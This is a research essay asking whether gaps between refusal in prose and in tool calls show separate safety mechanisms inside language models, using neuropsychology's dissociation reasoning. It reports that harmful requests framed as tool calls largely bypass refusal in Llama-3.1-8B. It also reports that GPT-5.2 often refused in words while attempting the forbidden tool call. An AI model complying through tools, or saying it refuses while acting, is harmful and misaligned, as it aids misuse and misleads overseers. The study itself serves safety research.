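# Can behavioral dissociations in refusal reveal separate safety mechanisms inside language models?

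## Refusal, format and the meaning of a separate mechanism

Chat models are language models trained to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. How often a model refuses depends on both the content of the request and the format. Format is the form in which the user makes the request or requires the answer, and it can vary while the content stays the same. Formats include ordinary prose, multiple-choice items, structured text such as JSON (a notation that programs use to exchange data), and tool calls, in which the model writes a command for other software to carry out, such as sending an email or changing a file.

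Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight models harmful requests from a public test set in several formats. The difference in refusal rate between two formats of the same requests is the format gap. It was widest for Llama-3.1-8B, a chat model that Meta released in 2024, at 84 percentage points. The model refused 94% of the requests when the prompt called for a conversational reply, and about 10% when the prompt supplied the relevant tools and an instruction to use them. The narrowest gap was 15.5 points, for Gemma-4-12B.

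A gap between refusal in prose and refusal in tool calls, however wide, is consistent with several quite different arrangements inside the model and one outside it. One possibility is that the model has one safety mechanism for conversation and another, weaker one for tool calls. Neuropsychologists reason in a similar way when brain damage takes away one of a patient's abilities and spares another, and they give special weight to a double dissociation, in which a second patient shows the opposite pattern. The difference matters to developers because strengthening refusal in prose may leave tool calls as weak as before if the mechanisms are separate, whereas a single repair might fix both if they share one mechanism.

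### How a model learns to refuse

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which doesn't give it a settled habit of refusing requests. In instruction tuning, they then train it on example requests paired with good replies. Refusal training adds harmful requests paired with replies that decline them.

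*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on the family that includes Llama-3.1-8B, describes mixing safety examples with ordinary helpful ones in a single stage of tuning, then adding preference training, which uses pairs of responses to shift the model toward the better one. The safety examples include borderline prompts, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because a model trained only on harmful examples tends to refuse too much. Meta tracked how often the model broke a safety policy against how often it refused a request it could have answered safely. The 8-billion-parameter models needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter models to reach comparable safety.

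With that recipe, Meta found that safety training in English did not readily carry over to other languages, so each language needed its own data. Its safety work on tool use concentrated on one tool, web search. If a model learns refusal mostly from one kind of example, its refusal may well be weaker on other kinds. This is a plausible origin for the gap, but Rodríguez and colleagues could not determine which stage of training produces it.

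### What counts as a refusal

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, define the refusal rate as the fraction of responses that decline the request. This definition is hard to apply across formats. Rodríguez and colleagues had a second language model judge the conversational replies, but for tool calls they used a program that looked for the harmful command. These two methods can disagree about the same response. In *Mind the GAP* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2, under instructions that encouraged tool use, refused in words 266 times but attempted a forbidden tool call in 211 of those interactions. Only 55 of these verbal refusals would count as refusals if scored by the model's actions.

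*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) distinguishes formal refusal ("I cannot...") from deflection, in which the model changes the subject or recasts the request without openly declining. Switching off a set of internal features in one late layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT cut formal refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 75%. Of the 25 points lost, 15 went to deflection and 10 to responses that were neither. A scorer who counts only formal refusals would therefore report a 25-point drop, while one who also counts deflections would report a 10-point drop. If one format tends to produce formal refusals and another tends to produce deflections, the choice of scorer can by itself create a gap between them. There is little point in looking for a mechanism behind such a gap until someone has ruled this out.

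### Directions, probes and ablation

Llama-3.1-8B, like nearly all chat models, is a transformer, a network built as a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes transformers in a way that suits the study of refusal. Each token enters the network as a vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. The residual stream is the running total of the original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Within a layer, attention heads work in parallel, copying information from one token's position to another's. The layer's neurons then work on each position separately, and each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the stream in proportion to how active it is. After the last layer, the model turns the total at the final position into probabilities for the next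 token.

No single entry in these vectors stands for harmfulness. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, along with the weights that connect to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are lines through the space. The usual recipe, which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied to refusal in 13 chat models, is the difference in means. Record the residual stream just before the first word of the answer, average it over many harmful prompts (μ₁) and over many benign ones (μ₀), subtract, and scale the result to length one:

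r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

For a new prompt with residual vector x, the dot product x · r tends to be high for harmful requests and low for benign ones. It is one way to measure the harm signal, the part of the model's internal state from which an observer can tell whether a request is harmful. The model's refusal threshold is the value of x · r at which it refuses half the time.

An experimenter can also find a refusal direction, rather than a harm direction, by contrasting harmful requests that the model refused with harmful requests that it answered. The distinction matters because a model could represent a request as harmful and still comply. However, Gupta and colleagues found that the two directions were similar in five models, with cosine similarities of 0.69 to 0.86 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). An intervention on one will therefore usually affect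 the other.

A probe is a simple classifier that works on the same vectors. It labels a request harmful when

w · x + b > 0

where the experimenter fits the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples. Setting w equal to r gives the crudest version. The usual score for a probe is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request ranks above a randomly chosen benign one, so that 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A good score means that the information is present in the model. Whether anything later in the network makes use of it is another matter.

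Ablation addresses use. To ablate a direction, the experimenter subtracts from the residual stream whatever part of it lies along r and leaves the rest alone:

x′ = x − (x · r) r

The equivalent for a neuron or an attention head is to replace its output with zero or with its average. If refusals then fall further than they do after removing a random direction or a random set of neurons, the ablated part contributed to them. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula but cautions that such interventions test whether a direction is relevant to refusal and do not establish that harm affects refusal through that direction.

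### Five arrangements that produce a format gap

Rodríguez and colleagues list three places where tool use could interfere with refusal. The model might represent the harm differently, turn the same representation into a different decision, or reach the same decision but fail to express it before making the tool call. Spelling these out and allowing for refusals that come from outside the model gives five arrangements.

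1. Separate detectors. One part of the model registers harm in prose and another registers it in tool calls, and the part for tool calls is weaker.
2. Separate routes. A single detector serves every format, but the path from detection to refusal runs through different components in each, and one path works less well.
3. A shifted threshold. One detector and one route serve every format. The format changes only how strong the harm signal must be before the model refuses.
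4. Competition. A single safety process pushes toward refusal while some other process pushes toward an answer in the demanded form, such as a valid tool call. In some formats the push toward the form is stronger.
5. An outside filter. A separate program screens what goes into or comes out of the model, and it catches more in one format than in another. Meta's Llama Guard 3, a classifier that developers can place around a chat model, is a program of this sort.

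The size of a gap reveals little about whether the mechanisms are separate, because a shifted threshold alone can produce a large one. Suppose ten harmful requests carry harm signals of 1 through 10, and the model refuses whenever the signal exceeds its threshold. It refuses all ten with a threshold of 0.5 but only one with a threshold of 9.5. That gap is as wide as the one in Llama-3.1-8B, even though all the detectors and connections are still shared.

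Competition between refusing and producing the demanded form looks the same from outside as a shifted threshold. Suppose the model refuses when s, the push toward refusal, is greater than d, the push toward the demanded form. An observer who sees only refusals and harm signals will describe d as a threshold. Under competition, though, d belongs to a process with another function, such as composing a well-formed command, which an experimenter could find and weaken. The line between the two arrangements is not sharp, because something in the network has to move a threshold too. Separate routes to refusal can also look like a shifted threshold if each needs a different amount of signal.

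An outside filter is the easiest of the five to exclude. Rodríguez and colleagues used models with public weights and recorded their internal activations, so a filter is unlikely in the opening case. Someone who tests a commercial service from outside doesn't have that assurance.

### Three senses of "separate"

*Mechanistic?* (2024) defines a causal mechanism as a function that maps cause variables to effect variables in a causal model. Nearly any step in a network fits this definition, so whether a model has separate safety mechanisms depends mainly on what "separate" means, and the word has at least three senses.

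Two mechanisms may be separate in the sense that they use different information. For example, a detector for prose might respond to the topic of a request, and a detector for tool calls to the name of the command. They may also consist of different neurons, heads or connections, or they may be independent under intervention. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) gives a strict form of this independence, in which changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged and knowing one gives no information about the others. Which of these senses apply depends on the arrangement.

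| Arrangement | Different information about harm? | Different components? | Independent under intervention? | Separate safety mechanisms inside the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate detectors | Perhaps; they may also duplicate each other | Yes | Yes, if either works without the other | Yes |
| Separate routes | No | Yes, after detection | The routes are; detection is common to both | Yes for producing refusal, no for detecting harm |
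| Shifted threshold | No | Only whatever carries the format | No | No |
| Competition | No | Only outside the safety process | Safety from formatting, but not safety in one format from safety in another | No |
| Outside filter | Depends on the filter | Yes | Yes | No; it is separate but not inside |

Using different components is the weakest of the three senses in which mechanisms can be separate. Under the formal definition in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), even individual attention heads count as separable components with distinct mechanisms, so every model has a great many separate mechanisms in this sense. Research on circuits, subsets of components and connections that reproduce most of a model's performance on a task, raises a more serious objection. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five small language models, all for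 the same copying task, varying only how common the copied words were. The circuits for rare and common words looked different. Yet connections that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency band also helped with the other bands, and in every model but the smallest, a core common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The tests could detect a real difference, and did so in six small networks that used different groups of components for two different rules. Finding that different neurons are active for refusal in prose and in tool calls is therefore not yet enough to establish two mechanisms.

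Two mechanisms can be separate and still share some parts. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compared circuits for grammatical tasks with circuits for other uses of language and found that every circuit included all of the models' neuron layers. When the comparison left out the part common to all tasks, the circuits shrank to half their size or less. Similarly, the brain's visual areas are active whether a person reads sentences or nonsense. Refusal in prose and refusal in tool calls will share the machinery for reading English, whether or not their mechanisms are separate.

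Mechanisms can also be separate at one stage of processing and shared at the next. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) compared circuits for the same task posed in text and in pictures, and divided each circuit into parts that handle the data, handle the question and generate the answer. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) made the same division for text and audio, then swapped the parts between them. Swapping the data parts reduced performance almost to chance, while swapping the later parts left it nearly intact. Refusal could follow the same pattern, with separate early stages and shared later ones, or the reverse, with shared detection and separate routes to refusal.

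For safety, independence under intervention is the preferable sense of "separate" because it is the only one of the three that bears directly on whether a repair made in one format will carry over to another, or whether damage in one will spread. This independence comes in degrees, and any conclusion about it should state which stage of refusal it concerns.

### What each kind of evidence can tell apart

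Refusal rates alone show that a gap exists, but they are consistent with all five arrangements. Running the model directly from its weights, with no surrounding system, rules out the external filter.

Probes can provide evidence about how a model detects harm. If a probe trained on prose also identifies harmful tool calls, the same information is available in both formats, so the model is unlikely to have detectors that respond to different properties. It could still have two detectors that respond to the same properties. If the probe fails on tool calls, the result is harder to interpret, because the probe may have learned the wording of the prose prompts. Refusal rates at equal levels of harm signal provide evidence that the probe's score cannot. If the model refuses less often in tool calls at the same level, the difference arises after detection, and separate routes, a shifted threshold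 or competition could each explain it.

An experimenter has to intervene on the model to separate those three. One test is to ablate the components that matter most for refusal in prose and count refusals in both formats, then do the same with the components that matter most in tool calls. If each ablation reduces refusals only in its own format, that suggests separate routes, while a drop in both formats after either ablation suggests a common one. The result is ambiguous if only one of the ablations reduces refusals in both formats. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) faces a similar ambiguity when it applies a circuit found on one variant of a task to another. Failure in both directions is its strongest evidence for different mechanisms, whereas success in only one direction may mean that one mechanism contains the other or that the two partly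 overlap.

In a second test, the experimenter copies the value of the harm signal from the prose version of a request into the tool-call version and checks whether the model now refuses. If it does, a weakened signal was at least part of the reason it had not refused before. Otherwise, the cause may lie later in the model's computation, or the single direction that the experimenter restored may have been only part of the signal.

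To test the competition explanation, researchers could weaken the process that produces the required format while leaving the harm signal unchanged. If refusals returned, that would support the explanation, provided the model could still produce the format for harmless requests. Without that check, a model that had only lost the ability to write tool calls would look like one that had started refusing harmful requests again.

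## The inference from dissociation to separate functions in neuropsychology

Cognitive neuropsychologists study what people can and cannot do after brain damage to work out how the undamaged mind is organized. Their central inference dates to 1825, when the physician Bouillaud held that two activities are functionally separate if damage can disrupt either one without the other, according to *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003). Later in the century, Paul Broca traced language to a particular area of the brain, and other neurologists drew diagrams of language centers joined by connections, with each break causing a different disorder. *Discovery Problem and Cognitive Neuropsychology* recounts that these diagrams fell out of favor, partly because they often rested on a few unusual cases. Psychologists revived them in the 1960s but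 were less interested in where each part lay in the brain.

In 1955, the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber gave the inference its first clear definition. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, reconstructs the problem Teuber had in mind. Damage to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, makes it harder for patients to tell things apart by sight. Suppose it leaves their ability to tell things apart by touch intact. This is a single dissociation, in which one task is impaired while another is spared. It suggests that the temporal lobes serve vision in particular, but Teuber saw that both abilities might depend on them and vision might simply be more fragile. Better evidence would come from another patient, with damage elsewhere, who could no longer tell things apart by touch but still could by sight. Teuber called the combined pattern a double dissociation and said that "conclusive proof"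 required it.

Tim Shallice's book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988) turned this into a general method for studying the mind. Researchers now used dissociations to infer separate components of the mind, whatever their location, and most cognitive neuropsychologists dropped Teuber's condition that the two patients have damage in different places. Shallice held that a patient should do extremely badly on one task and normally, or at least very much better, on the other. He later argued in *Precis of From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1991) that insisting on such clear cases minimizes misleading ones.

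### The reading patients KT and WB

Reading aloud became the best-known application of this inference. English has regular words such as *mint*, which follow the usual rules of pronunciation, and irregular words such as *pint*, which break them. Readers can also pronounce invented strings such as *slint*, which psychologists call non-words.

Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, cites two extreme cases. The patient KT, who had surface dyslexia, read 100% of regular words and non-words but only 47% of irregular words. WB, who had phonological dyslexia, read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest non-words.

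The dual-route model of reading explains both patients. On the lexical route, a reader recognizes a whole word and retrieves its stored pronunciation. On the non-lexical route, the reader builds a pronunciation from rules that link letters to sounds. Both routes can produce the correct pronunciation of *mint*, but *pint* requires the lexical route because it breaks the rules, and *slint* requires the non-lexical route because it has no stored pronunciation. Damage to the lexical route should therefore produce a patient like KT, and damage to the non-lexical route a patient like WB. The model also explains why people with surface dyslexia apply the rules to words that don't follow them, for example by rhyming *pint* with *mint*.

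However, Bullinaria points out that modules working one after another, instead of side by side, could also account for the same two patients' scores. A double dissociation may suggest separate parts without showing how they are connected.

### Why two patients are better than one

KT's scores alone would be weak evidence for two routes, because irregular words may just be harder than the rest and so be the first affected when a single reading system weakens. WB's scores alone would also be weak evidence, since non-words may be the harder items. Together, the two patients' scores rule out this simple appeal to difficulty, because KT's would require irregular words to be harder than non-words and WB's would require the reverse. Shallice found a gap in this argument, the resource artifact, in which two tasks depend on one shared resource but performance on each varies with that resource along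 a differently shaped curve.

Karl Lashley's experiments on rats show that a difference in difficulty alone can produce a dissociation. Lashley reported that destroying more than 15% of a rat's cortex, in any part, seriously disturbed its habit of running a complex maze, while the habit of running a simpler maze survived the loss of as much as 50%. Someone who saw only a rat with 30% damage would find the first habit disturbed and the second intact, and might wrongly conclude that they depended on different parts of the brain.

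Losing two abilities together is even weaker evidence about their underlying functions. Neurologists once grouped difficulty with calculation, confusion of left and right, and some other apparently unrelated problems under the name Gerstmann syndrome, and psychologists speculated about what function the symptoms had in common. But later patients had some of the symptoms without the others. The brain areas involved are close together, so one injury tends to damage them all.

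A single dissociation can still be decisive against a particular theory. In the 1960s, the dominant model of memory held that information reaches long-term memory only through short-term memory. After surgery on both temporal lobes, the patient HM could not commit new events to long-term memory but could still repeat six digits forward and five backward. This fits the model, because long-term memory needs everything short-term memory needs plus something more, which the surgery could have removed. KF, who had suffered a severe head injury, showed the opposite pattern. Given two digits, KF could recall only the first, yet learned new material at a normal level. When Shallice first heard of the case, he thought it was theoretically impossible, as the dominant model implied. The two patients together form a double dissociation, but KF's case was the main evidence against the model.

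### What the inference assumes

Drawing conclusions about the normal mind from patients requires several assumptions. Davies sets out three, two of them in terms taken from the neuropsychologist Alfonso Caramazza.

- Modularity: the normal mind consists of components that work somewhat independently. If it does not, there are no separate parts for damage to reveal.
- Subtractivity, which Caramazza called transparency: damage can remove or weaken a component, but it does not add new ones or reorganize the rest. Otherwise KT's reading might reflect a system that the injured brain had rebuilt, and would reveal little about the normal one.
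- Universality: all undamaged people have the same components. Otherwise KT and WB may never have had the same reading system, and there would be no reason to combine their results.

Shallice lists nine assumptions. One is that healthy people differ from one another much less than damage changes a patient. The method also implicitly requires modules to lie far enough apart in the brain for an injury to damage one and spare another. If modules were thoroughly intermixed, no patient would show a dissociation, even if the mind were perfectly modular.

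Subtractivity, the usual assumption that undamaged components go on working as they did before, has attracted particular criticism. Farah (1994) challenges it in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*. When the parts of a system constantly influence one another, losing one may change how the healthy ones behave. Patients also find ways around their difficulties. This does not violate subtractivity, since they can use old components in new ways, but it can hide an impairment or make a spared ability look more normal than it is.

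### Chater's athletes

Even if all these assumptions hold, a double dissociation need not reveal two systems. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, describes two athletes, one with blisters from too much javelin practice and another with blisters from too much shot-putting. Each can still do the other's event reasonably well, because the javelin and the shot press on different parts of the hand. Both events use the same hand and essentially the whole motor system, and differ only in how heavily they load particular patches of skin. But a scientist who could observe only the flight of javelins and shots, and not the athletes' bodies, might infer that people have a separate motor system for each event.

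Chater has a similar example about food. One person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. Both foods pass through the same digestive system, which presumably treats them differently only in some subtle chemical steps near the end.

A double dissociation can arise even when two tasks depend equally on the same parts, if the tasks differ in which injuries a person can work around. For example, a healthy person uses both the legs and the right hand to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. Someone who injures the right hand can no longer write properly but can still pick fruit with the left. If the legs are injured instead, the person can write from a chair but can't pick fruit properly.

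How serious the objection is depends on what one wants to conclude. The allergies do reveal two processes that can fail independently, and we would not expect a cure for one to cure the other. The processes are therefore separate by the standard of independence under intervention, though the separation is much smaller than "two digestive systems" implies. The athletes are a harder case because both patches of skin play some part in both throws. A deeper wound to either patch could well spoil both throws, and the apparent separation would then vanish. Chater concludes that double dissociation is not a reliable general method for finding the structure of the mind, though particular dissociations, including single ones, can still rule out particular theories.

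### Proof or best explanation

Some readers took Teuber's phrase about conclusive proof to mean that a double dissociation logically guarantees separate functions. The neuropsychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz denied this as early as 1968, but the debate continued. Guy Van Orden, Bruce Pennington and Gregory Stone asked in 2001 what double dissociations prove, and John Dunn and Kim Kirsner asked in 2003 what we can infer from them. Dunn and Kirsner had earlier proposed a stricter pattern, the reversed association. As Kadlec and van Rooij (2003) explain in *Beyond Existence*, this pattern does rule out a single process if performance on each task only ever rises, or only ever falls, as the process becomes more efficient. One worry in this debate is circularity. A researcher who already believes in modules can dismiss any patient who doesn't fit as an impure case, or can add another module, so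 no patient can count as evidence against the belief.

Glymour (1994), in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, took a more formal approach and asked what a scientist could learn from an unlimited supply of patients. Glymour represents a mind as a diagram with paths running from inputs, through modules, to outputs. He assumes that damage deletes modules or connections, that an ability fails if any of its normal paths is broken, and that every possible pattern of damage eventually appears. The scientist succeeds by eventually settling on the right diagram, even without knowing when this has happened.

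Glymour found that, under these conditions, patients' profiles can rule out many of the alternative diagrams. For example, two inputs and two outputs give four abilities, one for each pairing. If all four run through one shared module, no injury can remove exactly one of them. Breaking an input's connection removes both abilities that start there, breaking an output's connection removes both that end there, and destroying the module removes all four. A single patient who has lost just one ability would therefore refute that diagram. Some differences can't be detected, such as the one between a single module and two that always work in sequence.

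The inference becomes much weaker once damage can be partial. Glymour imagines a person who names shapes using two modules in a row. Rectangles and ovals both need both modules, but ovals demand more of the earlier module and rectangles demand more of the later one. Slight damage to the earlier module leaves a patient who can name only rectangles, and slight damage to the later one leaves a patient who can name only ovals. This is a double dissociation, even though both shapes use the same route and no part is reserved for either. Chater's blisters example has the same logic. Glymour concluded that researchers need independent evidence of how much each task demands of each module, because nearly everything else depends on it. He did not conclude that the field was futile.

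The philosopher Jeffrey Bub replied that Glymour had asked for too much detail. *Discovery Problem and Cognitive Neuropsychology* reports Bub's argument that if two modules always work in sequence, one should treat them as a single module and assume that every task gets worse as that module's one resource shrinks. These assumptions rule out the counterexample of the rectangle and the oval, but they may not hold in a real system.

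Davies's answer is that the demand for proof was misplaced from the start. No science deduces its theories from its data, and nobody writes papers complaining that reaction times don't prove anything. Evidence only has to shift the balance between competing theories. Let T₂ be the theory that two tasks have separate routes, T₁ the theory that they share one, and D the finding of a double dissociation. Bayes' theorem gives

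P(T₂ | D) / P(T₁ | D) = [P(D | T₂) / P(D | T₁)] × [P(T₂) / P(T₁)]

The left ratio is how strongly the scientist should favor the two-route explanation after seeing the patients, and the last ratio is how strongly the scientist favored it before. The middle ratio measures how much the evidence changes that preference.

Davies illustrates this with made-up numbers and a simplified brain that has only two locations. If there is one route, spread over the whole brain, the chance that two patients form a double dissociation is 0.001. If there are two routes, the chance is also 0.001 when both are spread over the whole brain. When each route has its own location, the chance is 0.1 if the patients' injuries are in different places and zero if they are in the same place. If spread and localized routes are equally likely, and so are injuries in the same and different places, the average chance for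 two routes is 0.0255, so a double dissociation favors two routes over one by a factor of 25.5. If a scan then shows that the injuries are in different places, the factor rises to 50.5. Teuber's condition about location is therefore useful even for testing a theory that is only about the mind.

This extra support assumes that each route is probably in the same part of the brain in both patients. If the two routes were as likely as not to have swapped places from one patient to the other, learning that the injuries are in different places would add nothing, and the factor would stay at 25.5. The conclusion also depends on how likely the scientist thought two routes were before seeing the patients. Someone who thought two routes were a hundred times less likely than one would, after a factor of 50.5, still consider one route about twice as likely as two.

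Davies has the stronger argument, since hardly any theory in psychology could meet a demand for proof. But accepting it means that the strength of the evidence from a double dissociation depends on the rival explanations. A double dissociation is strong evidence for separate routes when the only rival explanation makes it very unlikely, but the evidence becomes weak if someone describes a plausible system without separate routes that would often produce the same result.

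### The patient, the lesion and the task in refusal

To apply this reasoning to refusal, one has to decide what corresponds to the patient, the lesion and the task. The model is the obvious counterpart of the patient. The task is to refuse harmful requests in a given format, so refusing in prose and refusing in tool calls are separate tasks.

Switching to tool calls gives an intact model a different task, so it isn't comparable to a lesion, even though it seems to remove refusal much as an injury removes the ability to read. Llama-3.1-8B has the same weights when it complies with a harmful request through tools as when it refuses the same request in conversation, and it is as likely as before to refuse the next request in prose. Similarly, a healthy person can repeat six digits but not twelve, and nobody infers from this that people have a separate memory for long lists.

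A format gap in one model is therefore at most a single dissociation. It may be less than that, because neuropsychologists call a task impaired when a patient does worse on it than undamaged people do. There was no undamaged version of Llama-3.1-8B that reliably refused harmful tool calls, so the gap may reflect something the model never learned rather than an ability it lost.

The gap can still count against particular theories. Suppose a theory says that refusing in tool calls takes everything that refusing in prose takes, plus the ability to stop before writing a command. Llama-3.1-8B fits this theory, as HM fitted the old model of memory. A model that reliably refused in tool calls but complied in prose would count against the theory, as KF counted against the old model.

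Using two different models as the two patients, one weak in tool calls and the other weak in prose, is problematic because they may never have had the same system. Suppose both models receive the ten requests with harm signals of 1 through 10, and each has one detector and one route to refusal. Training has left model A with a refusal threshold of 0.5 in prose and 9.5 in tool calls, and model B with the reverse. Model A refuses all ten requests in prose and one in tool calls, while model B refuses one in prose and all ten in tool calls. The models show opposite weaknesses, yet neither has a separate mechanism for either format. Shallice's assumption that healthy individuals differ only slightly is reasonable for people reading common words but poor for chat models from different developers, whose format gaps varied widely in the tests by Rodríguez and colleagues.

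### What a double dissociation in refusal would require

The better patients are two copies of one model, which an experimenter damages in different ways, for instance by ablating different components. Universality then holds exactly, because the copies had identical weights before the damage. The results would have to look something like these invented figures:

| | Refusals in prose | Refusals in tool calls |
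|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 90% | 80% |
| Copy A, after damage to one set of components | 20% | 78% |
| Copy B, after damage to another set | 88% | 15% |

Each copy refuses about as often as the intact model in one format and far less often in the other. Copy A also refuses more often than copy B in tool calls and less often in prose. Shallice considered this reversal between patients essential because it rules out the simplest kind of resource artifact.

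The intact model must refuse often in both formats, since otherwise its refusal rate has little room to fall. Llama-3.1-8B would be a bad choice because its refusal rate in tool calls could fall by only about 10 points. A model with similar refusal rates in the two formats is more promising, provided both rates are high.

The damage must also be specific to refusal. A copy that produces gibberish has stopped refusing only because it can no longer respond coherently to anything. A copy that refuses every request, including harmless ones, would wrongly appear to have kept its normal refusals. Both damaged copies must therefore still answer harmless requests properly in both formats.

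An apparent dissociation may also be due to chance. Bates and colleagues complain that neuropsychologists often judge dissociations by eye, without asking how unusual they are. The more weakly scores on two tasks correlate, the larger the difference between a patient's scores must be to count as unusual. They examined pairs of tests with correlations from 0.21 to 0.84 in two large groups of patients, and found that researchers who ignore the correlation could miss many dissociated cases, especially on closely related tests. An experimenter with a language model can create a comparison group by damaging many copies at random and to a similar extent, then measure refusal in both formats and check whether copies A and B fall outside the usual spread.

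Models are in some respects better subjects for lesion studies than people are. The experimenter knows exactly where the damage is, and each component is in the same place in every copy of the model, so Davies's extra support from location applies in full. Subtractivity is less secure. Ablation adds no new parts and leaves the other weights alone, but later layers then receive activations unlike any that occurred in training, and may respond in ways they never did in the intact model. This is Farah's worry applied to models. Further training is a worse substitute for a lesion than ablation is, because it can build something new.

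Even results as clean as those in the table would not rule out the explanation in Chater's blisters example. Both formats might use the components that the experimenter damaged in copy A, with prose depending on them more. Clinicians can't injure a patient further to find out, but an experimenter can increase the damage to a model step by step. If refusals in tool calls begin to fall as well, the two formats share those components to some degree. If they hold steady even after the components are completely removed, refusal in tool calls either never needed them or, like the fruit-picker with an injured hand, has a substitute for them.

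## How one shared resource can produce a double dissociation

Psychologists explain resource artifacts with performance/capacity curves, which show how well someone does a task at each level of a limited resource, such as attention. Bates and colleagues sketch three. On one task, performance falls in proportion to capacity. On a well-practiced task, it stays near perfect until much of the capacity is gone and then drops sharply. The third curve is S-shaped, so losing up to 30% of capacity has almost no effect on performance, but further losses reduce it greatly. Neuropsychologists often assume the proportional curve, though it is fairly rare in research on attention, where the other two are common.

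Suppose two patients differ only in how much capacity they have left. The first, with 75%, does worse than normal on the proportional task but about normally on the S-shaped one. The second, with 30%, has trouble with both, but more with the S-shaped task, because at that capacity its curve is below the proportional one. The two patients therefore show opposite patterns, though they do equally well on the well-practiced task. A researcher with only the scores might infer separate systems for the first two tasks and an undamaged third system, even though there is only one resource.

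One shared resource can produce a double dissociation only if the two tasks' performance curves cross. If the harder task's curve lies below the easier one's at every level of damage, as with Lashley's two mazes, damage to the resource can make only the harder task look selectively impaired.

### A worked example with refusal

The harm signal could be a shared resource of this kind. Suppose one signal, h, drives refusal in both formats, and models differ only in how strong a signal a given set of harmful requests produces in them. Let the share of requests refused be

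prose: p = σ(h − 1)

tool calls: t = σ(4(h − 2))

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when x is 0. The refusal threshold is therefore 1 in prose and 2 in tool calls. The factor of 4 makes the tool-call curve steeper, so a small change in the signal near the threshold has a larger effect in tool calls than in prose. These equations and the models below are invented.

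| | Harm signal | Refusals in prose | Refusals in tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.5 | 62% | 12% |
| Model 2 | 3 | 88% | 98% |

Model 1 refuses much more often in prose than in tool calls, and Model 2 refuses more often in tool calls. Both models use the same mechanism for both formats and differ only in h, although the results could suggest that each has a strong safety mechanism for one format and a weaker one for the other. The curves cross when h is about 2.33, where a model would refuse 79% of the requests in either format.

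This reversal requires the curves to differ in steepness as well as threshold. If they were equally steep, say σ(h − 1) and σ(h − 2), the model would refuse more often in prose at every value of h.

However, Model 2 refuses more often than Model 1 in both formats, even though the format with more refusals differs between the two models. Bullinaria points out that one resource can explain this kind of double dissociation, and that such patterns are rather easy to produce in artificial neural networks. They should not count as evidence for separate modules.

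### Plotting one format against the other

A stronger test is whether ranking the models by refusal rate gives the same order in both formats, regardless of which format each model refuses more often. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argued that a single process can produce both single and double dissociations, and proposed looking for a reversed association instead. In a reversed association, scores on two tasks rise together across some cases, while across others one score rises as the other falls.

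An analyst can look for this pattern on a graph using state-trace analysis, which Donald Bamber introduced in 1979. Each model is a point, with its refusal rate in prose on the horizontal axis and in tool calls on the vertical axis. The analyst then checks whether a single monotonic curve, one that either never falls or never rises, can pass through all the points. Newell and Dunn (2008) recommended the method to psychologists because they thought the field had inferred too many multiple-process theories from dissociations.

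One can find the curve for the invented models by solving the equation for prose, which gives h = 1 + ln(p / (1 − p)), and putting the result into the equation for tool calls:

t = σ(4 ln(p / (1 − p)) − 4)

The harm signal no longer appears in the equation, and t rises whenever p does. Every model that differs from Models 1 and 2 only in h must lie on this curve. Other equations would give a differently shaped curve, but it would still rise as long as a stronger signal meant more refusals in both formats.

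Model 3 refuses 75% of the requests in prose and 5% in tool calls. The curve pairs 75% in prose with 60% in tool calls, so Model 3 lies well below it. That gap alone is not conclusive, because a researcher with real data doesn't know the curve in advance. If Model 3 had refused 30% in tool calls, a different rising curve would have fitted all three models. At 5%, no rising curve fits, because Model 3 refuses more often than Model 1 in prose but less often in tool calls. No falling curve fits either, because Model 2 refuses more often than Model 1 in both. The three models form a reversed association.

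Models 1 and 3 would be enough if we could assume that a stronger signal never reduces refusals in either format. Kadlec and van Rooij note that, under this kind of assumption, two cases in opposite orders rule out a single process. Model 2 is needed only to exclude a process that increases refusals in one format and reduces them in the other.

State-trace analysis uses only the order of the models within each format and never compares percentages across formats, which is why Sadil, Cowell and Huber (2019) call it "scale-free". This is an advantage for refusal, where researchers may score the two formats differently. One scorer can be much stricter than the other without affecting the result, provided each puts the models in the right order. A scorer that ignores deflections might get the order wrong if some models deflect far more than others.

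### What a broken curve establishes

The same mechanism can explain model 3. Suppose its harm signal is 2.1 and its tool-call threshold is 2.83 instead of 2, with everything else unchanged. It then refuses 75% of the time in prose and 5% of the time in tool calls. Both formats still share detection and the route to refusal, but the models now differ in both signal strength and tool-call threshold, so their refusal rates no longer fall on a single curve.

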